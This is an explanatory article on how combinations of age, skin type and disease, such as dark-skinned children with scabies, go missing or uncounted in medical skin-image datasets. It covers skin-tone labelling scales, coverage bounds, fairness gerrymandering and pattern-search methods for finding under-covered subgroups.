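# Patient groups missing from medical AI data: combinations of age, skin type and disease

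## What does it mean for a patient group to be missing from medical AI data?

Medical AI models learn to recognise disease from large collections of images, most of them labelled with a doctor's diagnosis. Some combinations of age, skin colour and disease hardly occur in these collections. A model may perform poorly on these patients, and developers cannot measure how poorly because they lack the images to test it on. Researchers have studied the problem most fully in skin imaging.

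One example would be a two-year-old in Malawi with dark skin and scabies, whose rash a health worker photographs with a phone. Scabies is an infestation by mites that burrow into the skin and cause intense itching. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Scabies* (2023) that it affects between 5% and 50% of children in resource-poor areas. Doctors usually diagnose it by looking. In adults the bumps and burrows are mainly on the fingers, wrists, limbs and belt area, but in small children the rash can extend to the palms, soles, ankles and scalp. On dark skin the burrows are hard to see, and the bumps may look dark or whitish, according to *Exploring Pediatric Dermatology in Skin of Color*. The usual redness may not show.

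To help this child, a model needs to have been trained on phone photos of scabies in small children with dark skin. If it were trained on pale adults with scabies, it would learn to expect the wrong colours and the wrong parts of the body. Photos of dark-skinned children with eczema would cover the skin type and age but not the disease. Mistaking scabies for eczema does harm, because scratched scabies often becomes infected and a steroid cream for eczema can make the infection worse. The rest of the household, who also need treatment for scabies, go without it.

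The kind of picture also matters. Clinical photographs are taken with an ordinary camera or phone, so their lighting and background vary. In dermoscopy, a trained user holds a lit magnifier on or just above a single spot, which gives evenly lit, fairly uniform close-ups. Total body photography records the whole skin surface with a dedicated camera system and remains largely restricted to academic centres, according to *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025). Most images in the older public datasets are dermoscopic and show pigmented spots such as moles and melanomas, according to *PASSION for Dermatology* (Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues, 2024). A close-up of one spot does not show how a rash is spread over the body, which is much of the evidence for scabies. Dermoscopy can reveal the mite's burrow, but *Exploring Pediatric Dermatology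 in Skin of Color* lists only six studies of its use in children with scabies, five of them in fair-skinned Asian patients.

Gottfrois and colleagues set out to collect the missing pictures. Between 2020 and 2023, dermatologists in Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania photographed 1,653 patients, many of them children, using phones that were common locally. The team then divided the pictures into training data and test data, as developers normally do. A model learns from the training data by predicting a diagnosis, comparing it with the recorded one and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the error. Developers hold back the test data until the end and use the model's score on these unseen cases to estimate how well it will do on new patients. Gottfrois and colleagues split the data 80/20 by patient rather than by image. They had 4,901 pictures of 1,653 people, so a split by image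 would have put pictures of the same rash in both sets and inflated the model's score.

A patient group can be missing from a model's training data, which gives the model no chance to learn about it. The group can also be missing from a benchmark, a test set that many teams use to compare their models. The published accuracy then doesn't measure how well the model works for that group, and a failure can go unnoticed until the model is used on real patients.

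### Absent, rare or unlabelled

A group is absent when a collection contains no image of it. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used collection, the ISIC 2018 Challenge dataset, whose 10,015 dermoscopic images cover seven diseases but not scabies. A model that learned only those seven must give the child a wrong answer, even if the collection included many dark-skinned toddlers.

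Even a collection made for these patients can have gaps. The PASSION records list 471 cases of scabies, but none under the body region "hair", although the scalp is a known site in small children. They list 198 fungal infections under that region. Doctors may have filed widespread rashes under the back or torso. Either way, a model could learn from these records that a rash on the scalp means a fungal infection.

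A rare group has some images, but too few to be of much use. *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions* (Alipour, Burke and Courtney, 2026) reports the counts for PAD-UFES-20, a collection of 2,298 skin-lesion images. On the six-step scale that dermatologists use, 876 images show skin type II, ten show type V and one shows type VI, the darkest. Because of that one image, a developer can truthfully say that the collection includes all six types. But a model's measured accuracy on that image can only be 0% or 100%, and even a few dozen images would leave a wide confidence interval (the range of true accuracies compatible with the result).

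The six counts for PAD-UFES-20 add up to only 1,494. The other 804 images have no skin type in their metadata, the information stored alongside each picture. More dark-skinned patients may be among them, present but unlabelled. Elsewhere this gap is much larger:

- The ISIC archive, the main public source of dermoscopic images, lacks skin type in its metadata, according to *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025).
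- The SCIN dataset consists of pictures that members of the public sent in after seeing a search advert. About half of them gave their age, sex and race, and skin type was among the items they were least likely to report, as *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024) records.
- When Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, used a model to fill in skin types across 1.1 million public images, the share with a value rose by 97.1 percentage points, so hardly any had a label before.

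The remedy depends on which of these problems a collection has. Someone has to find and photograph patients from an absent or rare group, but labelling the existing images may be enough for an unlabelled one. A model may have learned well from unlabelled patients, but nobody can check without first identifying their images.

### What a skin-type label measures

Skin tone is hard to label. The usual label is the Fitzpatrick skin type (FST), which runs from I to VI. According to *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI* (Goon, Banfield and colleagues, 2021), the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in the mid-1970s to choose the dose of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients with "white skin". It records how skin reacts to the sun: type I always burns and does not tan, type III tans after an initial burn, and type VI never burns. The original scale had four types. Type V, for brown skin,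 and type VI, for dark skin, came later. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* points out that these two are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin, while types I to IV are based on the response to sunlight. The scale therefore combines two different measurements, and four of its six types come from the original scale for white skin.

Weir and colleagues tested how well Fitzpatrick skin type (FST) tracks skin colour. They recruited 64 patients, spread about evenly over the six types, and measured the skin colour of 47 of them with a colorimeter. Readings from different types overlapped heavily, especially for types IV to VI, rather than forming the six separate clusters expected if the types corresponded to skin tones. The team concluded that FST "is not a proxy for skin tone".

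In many datasets, the skin type label is even less reliable because someone assigned it by looking at a picture. Weir and colleagues had users of a labelling app judge skin type from dermoscopic images, and the majority answer matched the type a dermatologist had determined in person only 55.8% of the time. For type IV, it matched 36.1% of the time.

One alternative is the Monk Skin Tone scale, ten printed shades that the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google Research. A rater holds the shades against the skin and picks the nearest. In the same study, it grouped the colorimeter readings somewhat better than FST did, though still weakly. Two raters in the clinic agreed well (a weighted kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, there is little public documentation of how Monk chose and spaced the shades, and raters from different parts of the world apply them differently.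 Lighting also affects the ratings, and the rater chose shades about 0.7 of a step lighter from photographs taken in white light than in person.

The individual typology angle (ITA) replaces the human eye with a formula:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* runs from blue to yellow. Skin with an L* of 70 and a b* of 15 has an ITA of about 53°. With the same b*, lowering L* to 40 reduces the ITA to about −34°. Kinyanjui and colleagues classified skin above 55° as very light and skin at or below 10° as dark.

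Because software can compute ITA from any colour image, researchers have often used it to add skin types to collections that have none, with poor results. Alipour and colleagues calculated ITA from patches of healthy skin in PAD-UFES-20 photographs, converted it to Fitzpatrick types and matched the dermatologists' labels 22.9% of the time. Labelling every patch type II would have matched 51.3%. Some of the mismatch comes from the Fitzpatrick labels, which never measured colour. Weir and colleagues' result is more damaging because they compared ITA with ITA, and the values from dermoscopic images showed almost no agreement with a colorimeter's at the same spots. Purpose-built instruments also give conflicting readings. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial devices on 52 foreheads, and one read about 36° darker than the other on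 average, enough to move a person across several categories.

The labels are still useful. Among those 52 people, self-reported Fitzpatrick type correlated strongly with each device's readings. In-person labels are more reliable than labels guessed from photographs, and will usually separate the lightest skin from the darkest. A count that pools types V and VI is safer than one that depends on telling IV from V.

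### From single attributes to combinations

An attribute is a recorded property of a patient or image, such as skin type, age band, sex or diagnosis. Patients who share values on two or more attributes form an intersectional subgroup, such as children with dark skin and scabies. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) give a real example with two attributes, using IJB-A, a US government set of face images built to be geographically diverse. They labelled one picture of each of its 500 subjects and grouped Fitzpatrick types IV to VI together as darker, because a label read off a picture can easily be one step out.

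| IJB-A subjects | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 22 (4.4%) | 80 (16.0%) | 102 (20.4%) |
| Lighter skin | 101 (20.2%) | 297 (59.4%) | 398 (79.6%) |
| All | 123 (24.6%) | 377 (75.4%) | 500 (100%) |

Each of the four inner boxes is a cell containing one intersectional subgroup. The totals at the edge give the marginal shares. Darker-skinned people of either sex make up 20.4% of the subjects, and women of any skin tone make up 24.6%. The joint share of darker-skinned women is 4.4%, or 22 people. A dataset description that listed only the marginal shares would omit this figure.

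The idea that such a group needs its own count is older than machine learning. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) criticised the "single-axis framework" of American discrimination law, which handled race and sex one at a time. Her leading case was *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the company over a seniority system that laid off the most recently hired workers first. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a later round of layoffs. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had employed women all along, though those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim, recommending that the plaintiffs join another suit, and refused to let them combine the two claims. The judge warned that doing so would create new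 protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

Each attribute added to a dataset audit multiplies the number of subgroups, which leaves fewer patients in each. Crenshaw described a similar problem with small samples in *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, where the court limited the plaintiff to statistics on Black women, a sample too small to prove her claim.

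*Gender Shades* applied this kind of analysis to software. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. In 2017 they used it to test commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified between 6.3% and 12.1% of all faces, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

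The Face++ results show most clearly why the cells matter. The error rate was 16.5% for darker-skinned people as a whole, but 0.7% for the men and 34.5% for the women. Nobody could have worked out the women's rate from the other three cells. The error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 6.0% for lighter-skinned women, and darker skin made almost no difference among men. If the effects of sex and skin type simply added up, the rate for darker-skinned women would have been about 6%.

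Those products are no longer current, and the cause of the gap was never fully settled. Kinyanjui and colleagues cite a follow-up in which researchers changed only the skin type of a face and found little effect on the classification. Buolamwini and Gebru had suggested that skin colour might go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were scarce in the training data. Finding out why a model fails in one cell takes a different experiment from measuring its error rate there.

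Medical researchers have since begun comparing groups, but mostly groups that discrimination law already recognises. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 67% grouped patients by sex, 64% by race or ethnicity, 36% by age, and only 14% by clinical facts such as the patient's disease. An auditor would need both age and diagnosis to find the child with scabies.

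## How can a collection look diverse while a combination is almost absent?

Gröger and colleagues built SkinMap, an atlas of skin images, by merging 29 public datasets. Of its 1,135,082 images, 3.0% (about 34,000) show children and 5.8% (about 66,000) show dark skin (type V or VI). Both numbers are large, but the atlas could contain anywhere from zero to about 34,000 images of dark-skinned children, because the two percentages don't determine how much the groups overlap.

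### What two shares reveal about their overlap

The marginal shares do set limits. If a is the share of images with one attribute value and b is the share with the other, then:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint share ≤ min(a, b)

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because images of dark-skinned children cannot outnumber images of children. The lower bound is above zero only when the two groups' shares add up to more than 100%. If 70% of images show adults and 80% show light skin, the shares add up to 150%, so at least 50% of the images must show light-skinned adults.

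In SkinMap, a + b is 8.8%, so the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is 3.0%, or about 34,000 images. For light-skinned adults, the same formula gives 91.2% to 94.2% of the atlas, a much narrower range relative to the group's size. Marginal shares can therefore give a close estimate of the majority's size but almost no information about a small group's.

A common shortcut is to assume that the attributes are independent, meaning that children make up the same share of dark-skinned patients as of everyone else. This gives 0.030 × 0.058 × 1,135,082, or about 1,975 dark-skinned children. The shortcut sometimes works, as with the IJB-A face images in the previous section, where it gives 25 darker-skinned women and the actual number was 22. It is riskier for a merged medical collection, because each source may contain photographs of a different kind of patient.

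SkinMap contains some dark-skinned children, since it includes 4,145 images from PASSION, the collection from sub-Saharan Africa. Gröger and colleagues nevertheless describe this combination of age and skin type as "effectively empty", which is hard to take literally given those images. Only a direct count can settle the number, and its accuracy will depend on the age and skin-type labels.

Adding sex as a third attribute increases the uncertainty. About 43.7% of SkinMap's images show female patients, so if the three attributes were independent, about 860 images would show dark-skinned girls, but the upper bound is still 34,000.

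### How merging datasets improves the headline figures

An invented collection of 10,000 images has the same shares of children and of dark skin as SkinMap, with 300 images of children and 580 of dark skin. Ten of these images show children with dark skin. To make the collection more diverse, its developers add 1,000 images from a children's hospital where all the patients have light skin and 1,000 from a clinic that treats only dark-skinned adults.

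| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Children | 300 (3.0%) | 1,300 (10.8%) |
| Dark skin | 580 (5.8%) | 1,580 (13.2%) |
| Dark-skinned children, if independent | 17 | 171 |
| Dark-skinned children, actual | 10 (0.10%) | 10 (0.08%) |

Both headline figures have more than doubled, but the collection has no new images of dark-skinned children, and their share has fallen slightly. An estimate that assumed age and skin type were independent would show a tenfold rise in the number of these images.

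Fewer than 1% of the dark-skinned patients in the merged collection are children, so a model trained on it could wrongly treat dark skin as a sign of an adult disease.

The developers could have done better with half as many new images. Adding 1,000 photographs of dark-skinned children would have raised the share of images showing children to 11.8% and dark skin to 14.4%. It would also have increased the number of images of dark-skinned children from ten to 1,010.

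### How quickly the cells multiply

Even a large collection runs short of images when an auditor divides it by several attributes at once. Fitzpatrick17k, for example, is one of the largest public sets of clinical skin photographs. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, took its 16,577 images from two online atlases of skin disease and had annotators label the skin types. The images cover 114 conditions, with 53 to 653 images of each.

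Six skin types, five age bands, two sexes and 114 conditions make 6 × 5 × 2 × 114 = 6,840 combinations. An even spread would put about 2.4 images in each. But the dataset paper describes labels for skin type and condition and none for age or sex, so nobody can count how many images each combination actually has.

Crossing only skin type and condition gives 684 cells, and the dataset looks nearly complete, with at least one image in 656 of them (96%). All 114 conditions appear in skin types I to III, 113 in type IV and 112 in type V. Only 89 appear in type VI, the darkest, so 25 conditions have no images in that skin type.

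One image is a low minimum, though. The annotators put 7,755 images in types I and II, 6,089 in types III and IV, and only 2,168 in types V and VI, and could not assign a type to the other 565. The percentages that Groh and colleagues report imply roughly 640 images of type VI, or an average of fewer than six per condition. If developers hold back a fifth of these for testing, they have about one test image per condition. Only about 45 of the type VI images show benign growths of any kind.

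Some gaps are missing rows in a table rather than empty cells. Groh and colleagues left out 22 categories of disease, including bacterial and fungal infections, so a table of the remaining 114 conditions has no rows for them. They excluded these categories because they were too broad, had poor images or were rare genetic conditions.

The number of usable images is also smaller than the total because some images are duplicates. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, searched for duplicates with software that turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. They found 1,425 pairs with a similarity above 0.95, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,402 of them as duplicates. In 803 of the 1,425 pairs, the two images had different skin-type labels, and in 199 the labels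 were more than one step apart. The same photograph can therefore count towards two cells, although it belongs in at most one.

The team removed duplicates and pictures of plants, animals and microscope slides. Where copies of an image had conflicting labels, they dropped every copy, because finding the right label would have required a dermatologist. The cleaned dataset has 11,394 images, an average of about 1.7 for each of the 6,840 cells. Cleaning makes the counts more accurate, but dropping every copy could also remove a real patient from a cell that had only one or two.

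Adding attributes quickly makes the problem worse. According to *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022), real applications typically involve 10 to 20 attributes on which the law forbids discrimination. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 subgroups, and twenty produce 1,048,576, almost one for every image in SkinMap. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns against treating each combination as a new attribute and applying the usual single-attribute methods, because most of the new groups would have too few people.

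### Why a representative sample can still be too small

A sample is representative if each group has the same share in it as in the patient population. Such a sample helps estimate how well a model will do on the average patient, but a group that is rare among the patients will be just as rare in the sample.

Daneshjou, Kovarik and Ko (2021), in *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology*, discuss a model trained and tested on cases from a teledermatology service, where doctors diagnose patients remotely. They consider such data better than textbook photographs. However, under 3% of the validation cases had type V skin, and only one had type VI. Even if the sample was representative of the service's patients, it had too few such cases to show how well the model worked on the darkest skin.

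Suppose that dark-skinned children make up 0.17% of patients, the share estimated for SkinMap by assuming that age and skin type are independent. A random sample of 10,000 patients would include about 17 of these children, and it would take a sample of more than 57,000 to include 100. If one in 20 of the children had scabies, finding 100 such cases would take over a million patients.

The alternative is to decide how many patients each combination needs and recruit until it has them. The overall accuracy then no longer describes the average patient. If a model is right for 50% of dark-skinned children and 90% of everyone else, it would score 70% on a test set split equally between the two groups. Developers can recover the average patient's result by weighting each group by its real share, which gives 89.9%. They need both numbers, because the 40-point gap between the groups has almost no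 effect on the weighted one.

Whether a group is rare also depends on where the patients come from. Even a proportional sample from a clinic in Malawi could include many dark-skinned children with scabies.

### How accuracy figures hide the same gap

A model can perform equally well across each attribute and still fail one combination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example in which a population is split evenly by race and sex, and a classifier gives a positive decision to every Black man and every white woman, but to nobody else. Men and women each get a positive decision half the time, and so do Black and white people. A check of either attribute alone would find perfect equality, although Black women and white men never get a positive decision.

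Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing voting districts to get a desired result. It doesn't have to be deliberate. In their experiments, standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen in medicine. Each cell gives the number of patients a model diagnosed correctly.

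| | Adults | Children | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 1,450 of 1,620 (89.5%) | 170 of 180 (94.4%) | 1,620 of 1,800 (90%) |
| Darker skin | 170 of 180 (94.4%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| All skin types | 1,620 of 1,800 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) |

The model is 90% accurate for adults, children, lighter skin and darker skin, yet it is wrong for half of the dark-skinned children. Dark-skinned adults outnumber these children nine to one, so slightly higher accuracy for the adults keeps the average for darker skin at 90%. Light-skinned children raise the average for children in the same way, so an auditor who compares ages also misses the failure.

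Those four 90% figures are compatible with any accuracy for dark-skinned children, from 0% to 100%. The model made 20 errors on dark-skinned patients and 20 on children, and these could have been the same 20 errors, one for each of the 20 dark-skinned children.

### What single-attribute results can guarantee

A low error rate in a group defined by one attribute also limits the error rate in its large subgroups. A subgroup's error rate cannot exceed the larger group's error rate divided by the subgroup's share of that group. Dark-skinned patients in the table have an error rate of 10%. If children made up half of them, the children's error rate could be at most 10% ÷ 0.5 = 20%. Children make up only a tenth, so their error rate could be as high as 100%.

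Molina and Loiseau worked out when a stronger guarantee is possible. They measure unfairness by comparing how often a model makes the same prediction for different groups. Suppose it predicts a disease up to 1.2 times as often for one skin type as for another, and up to 1.5 times as often for one age band as for another. If skin type and age are independent both in the population and among people who receive the same prediction, the model predicts the disease at most 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 times as often for one combination of skin type and age as for another. (They use logarithms, so their limit is written as a sum.)

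The example from Kearns and colleagues meets the first condition but not the second. Race and sex are unrelated in the population, but every man who gets a positive decision is Black. The medical table also fails the second condition when it is applied to errors instead of predictions. Of the 200 errors, 10% involve children and 10% involve dark skin. If age and skin type were independent among the errors, 1% would involve dark-skinned children, but 5% do.

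Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that real data will almost never meet both conditions. Their more general result allows the attributes to be related, but it lets a chosen fraction of cases exceed the limit. Shrinking this fraction loosens the limit, and going from 1% to 0.01% multiplies one part of it by ten. A group that makes up 0.17% of patients could fall entirely within an excluded 1%, so even a valid guarantee might not cover it.

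A model does worse on some combinations than on either attribute alone only because two separate effects add up. For example, it might lose 5 points of accuracy on dark skin and another 5 on children, and so 10 on dark-skinned children. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which examines audits of language models, points out that the usual rule for detecting intersectional bias flags such cases, because the combination lies further from the average than either attribute does alone. Dark-skinned children are worse off either way, but the remedy may differ. If the effects add up, more images of dark-skinned adults and light-skinned children might help. If the disease looks different in dark-skinned children, the model probably needs images of them.

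Tests on language models also suggest that it is hard to predict how combining attributes will affect bias. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) added more attributes to existing test questions about one attribute while keeping the task the same, which produced 479,066 new versions. The added attributes could change the conclusions drawn from the original questions, but they did not always make the bias worse.

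The evidence that fixing one attribute harms combinations is weaker. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), methods that narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point made the intersectional result worse in 69.9% of cases. The same thing happened in 55.0% of comparisons between ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point, so much of the apparent harm was normal variation between training runs. A single method accounted for almost all of the difference between the two rates.

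Checking every combination directly avoids these problems, but auditors must then decide how much a small group should count. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. In the medical table, the 40-point gap for dark-skinned children, who are 1% of patients, would count the same as a 4-point gap for a group ten times as large. They accept this because nobody can estimate a tiny group's results reliably. With the weighting, the data they need grows with the number of attributes rather than the much larger number of subgroups. Molina and Loiseau judge a model by its worst-treated group, whatever its size, and conclude that direct measurement is impossible with many attributes.

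Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, cite the objection that weighting by group size may leave small groups unprotected even when a model is very unfair to them. They also criticize using a fixed threshold for the unweighted gap, because it doesn't account for a result from ten people being less reliable than one from 10,000.

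## How are missing combinations found and counted?

An auditor who knows every patient's age, skin type and diagnosis can find the missing combinations by counting. The main difficulty is that there are many combinations to check. Most skin-image collections lack some of these labels, so a model has to predict them first, and its errors can outnumber the patients in a rare group. Other methods don't use labels and instead look for gaps in the distribution of the images.

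### Counting when the attributes are recorded

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) defines terms for finding and counting missing combinations. A pattern gives each attribute either a value or an X, meaning "any value". If the attributes are age, skin and diagnosis, the pattern (child, dark, X) matches every image of a dark-skinned child, whatever the diagnosis. A pattern's coverage is the number of images that match it, and a pattern is uncovered if its coverage is below a threshold the auditor chooses.

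Replacing one value in a pattern with an X gives a more general pattern, called a parent. The parents of (child, dark, scabies) are (child, dark, X), (child, X, scabies) and (X, dark, scabies). A pattern cannot have more images than any of its parents. If a collection has 18 images of dark-skinned children, at most 18 can show scabies or any other given disease. Listing every uncovered pattern would therefore be repetitive, so Asudeh and colleagues look for maximal uncovered patterns, those whose parents are all covered.

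The next table shows an invented collection of 1,000 images, with a threshold of 30.

| | Eczema | Scabies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned adults | 520 | 110 | 630 |
| Dark-skinned adults | 84 | 28 | 112 |
| Light-skinned children | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Dark-skinned children | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Everyone | 798 | 202 | 1,000 |

Each attribute takes one of two values or an X, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. All six single values pass, and the smallest, dark skin, has 130 images. Of the twelve patterns that specify two values, only (child, dark, X) fails, with 18 images. Its parents, dark skin and child (258 images), are both covered, so it is a maximal uncovered pattern.

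Three of the eight cells also have fewer than 30 images. Two of them contain dark-skinned children and add nothing new. The third contains 28 images of dark-skinned adults with scabies. Its parents all have at least 30 images (112 of dark-skinned adults, 138 of adults with scabies and 32 of dark-skinned people with scabies), so it is maximal as well. The collection therefore has too few images of two groups, dark-skinned children with either disease and dark-skinned adults with scabies.

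Asudeh and colleagues found many such gaps in a real dataset of 6,889 people with criminal records. Every value of sex, age, race and marital status had at least 10 people, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, meaning combinations with fewer than 10 people even though every broader combination had at least 10. Nineteen of these patterns specified only two values, such as widowed Hispanic people, of whom there were two.

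### Searching without counting everything

The simplest method counts every pattern. The previous section had 6,840 combinations of skin type, age, sex and condition. If each attribute can also be X, meaning any value, there are 7 × 6 × 3 × 115 = 14,490 patterns, which an ordinary computer can count quickly. But 35 yes-or-no attributes produce 3³⁵ patterns, or about 50 million billion.

To avoid counting them all, Asudeh and colleagues arrange the patterns in a graph. The all-X pattern is at the top, the fully specified cells are at the bottom, and lines connect each pattern to its parents. They then use three searches:

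- **Top-down:** This search starts with the most general pattern and ignores everything below an uncovered one. In the example, it skips only the two cells for dark-skinned children and counts the other 25 patterns. It saves more when there are large gaps near the top.
- **Bottom-up:** This search starts with the eight cells and relies on the fact that every parent of a covered pattern is covered. Only two of the twelve two-value patterns consist entirely of cells below 30: dark-skinned children (14 + 4 = 18) and dark-skinned people with scabies (28 + 4 = 32). The search ends after these two sums.
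- **DeepDiver:** This search follows one path down until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then climbs through uncovered parents until it finds a maximal one. It can then ignore everything above and below that pattern. In tests on up to a million Airbnb listings, it was at least about as fast as the other two at every threshold.

No search can be fast on every dataset, because the list of maximal uncovered patterns may itself be enormous. Asudeh and colleagues prove this with a dataset of n items and n yes-or-no attributes, where each item has a "yes" for a different attribute. They set the threshold at n/2 + 1. A pattern that requires "no" on half of the attributes matches n/2 items, one too few, and dropping any one requirement brings it up to the threshold. Every way of choosing half the attributes therefore gives a maximal uncovered pattern. Each single "yes" gives another, so the total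 is:

n + n! / ((n/2)!)²

For 20 items this is 184,776 patterns, and for 40 items it is about 138 billion. (The paper says that the total exceeds 2ⁿ, which is wrong, since four items give 10 patterns rather than more than 16. It still grows exponentially.)

Real data are usually easier to search. All three searches took less than two minutes on a million listings with up to 17 attributes. DeepDiver handled 35 attributes in about ten seconds when it looked only for patterns with one or two specified values. A search limited in this way would find the shortage of dark-skinned children in the example but miss the shortage of dark-skinned adults with scabies.

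### Choosing a threshold and discarding impossible combinations

The threshold of about 30 comes from general statistics rather than medicine. Asudeh and colleagues cite a rule of thumb based on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages become more predictable in larger samples. They also cite Seymour Sudman's 1976 book on sampling, which recommends at least 20 to 50 people for each minor subgroup.

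In a small test on the criminal records, they then trained a model to predict who had reoffended, adding Hispanic women to its training data 20 at a time. With none, the model was right for fewer than half of the Hispanic women in the test set. Its accuracy for this group rose as they added more, and the gains slowed at around 40. Its overall accuracy stayed at 76%.

This is weak support for using 30 in medical imaging. The test set had only 20 women, so one more correct answer raised accuracy by five points, and the model used four facts about each person instead of an image. In *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) ran a similar test with photographs, training a model to tell open eyes from closed ones using only people without glasses. It was 91.5% accurate overall but 81% for people with glasses. The gap narrowed as they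 added between 20 and 100 images of glasses wearers to each class, but the result does not show that 30 in particular is enough.

Counting images can also overstate the number of patients. PASSION, the collection from sub-Saharan Africa, has about three images per patient, so a cell could reach 30 images with ten patients.

Dividing age into bands can also hide gaps. A band for ages 0 to 17 could contain many teenagers with acne but no toddlers. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) describes an alternative without bands, in which a point is covered if at least k items lie within a chosen distance of it. For example, an auditor could count a two-year-old as covered only if the data included at least 30 patients within a year of that age.

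Whatever the threshold, some uncovered patterns will be impossible combinations, such as a man with a rash caused by pregnancy. These and real gaps both have a count of zero, so a computer cannot tell them apart. Asudeh and colleagues therefore ask an expert to write rules that exclude meaningless combinations. For the criminal records, they excluded people of unknown marital status and people under 20 who were not single.

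The second of those rules excludes a combination that exists, because some people do marry before 20. Similarly, if an expert excluded melanoma in dark-skinned children because it is rare, the audit would no longer report that those images were missing. The rule about unknown values makes sense for planning what to collect, but an auditor of medical images would also want to know how many patients the rule left out.

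### How SkinMap fills in missing labels

None of these searches works on unlabelled images. An individual typology angle calculated from the picture is a poor substitute for a skin-type label, as described earlier. Finding the healthy skin to measure does not seem to be the main obstacle. Kinyanjui and colleagues trained a model to outline healthy skin, and the resulting angles differed from those based on hand-drawn outlines by an average of only 0.4° for dermoscopic images and 3.6° for clinical photographs.

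SkinMap uses a more general method that can predict any attribute for which some images have labels. Gröger and colleagues first converted the metadata of its 29 source datasets to a common format. They then removed duplicates by matching identifiers, such as image or patient numbers. This would miss a photograph that appears under different names in two datasets. Their analysis suggests that this happened with SkinCAP, which they describe as effectively a subset of Fitzpatrick17k, but the atlas includes 4,000 images from SkinCAP as well as 16,574 from Fitzpatrick17k.

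Next, they trained eleven models to turn the images into embeddings. Eight learned to match each image with a caption based on its metadata, such as "Benign skin lesion on right leg, male, aged 60-69." The other three learned from the images alone. The team joined the eleven outputs and compressed them into one list of 1,024 numbers per image.

They then trained a linear probe for each attribute on the images labeled for that attribute. A linear probe is a simple model that multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. For skin type, sex, body region and place of origin, they used logistic regression, which gives a probability for each category. For age, they used ridge regression, which gives a number of years. Finally, they used the probes to predict the missing labels, a step known as imputation.

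The table shows how well this worked on images within the collection and on two datasets the team kept out of the embedding training: PAD-UFES-20 (the Brazilian phone photographs) and DDI (656 images from Stanford).

| Attribute | Measure | Within SkinMap | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Macro-F1 | 0.92 | 0.77 (PAD-UFES-20) |
| Place of origin | Macro-F1 | 0.86 | not reported |
| Body region | Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.42 (PAD-UFES-20) |
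| Skin type, six types | Macro-F1 | 0.57 | 0.29 (PAD-UFES-20) |
| Skin type, grouped | Macro-F1 | 0.75 | 0.76 (DDI) |
| Age | R² | 0.74 | 0.40 (PAD-UFES-20) |

F1 combines the share of images given a label that belong in that category with the share of images in that category that are given the label. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all categories, with rare ones counting as much as common ones. R² is the share of the variation in age that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average age for everyone.

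The two outside results for skin type probably measure different tasks, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Random guessing scores 0.38 on DDI, about as expected for three broad groups, and 0.20 on PAD-UFES-20. The PAD-UFES-20 score is also unstable, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.39. If the test included the dataset's single type VI image, a sixth of the score depended on that image.

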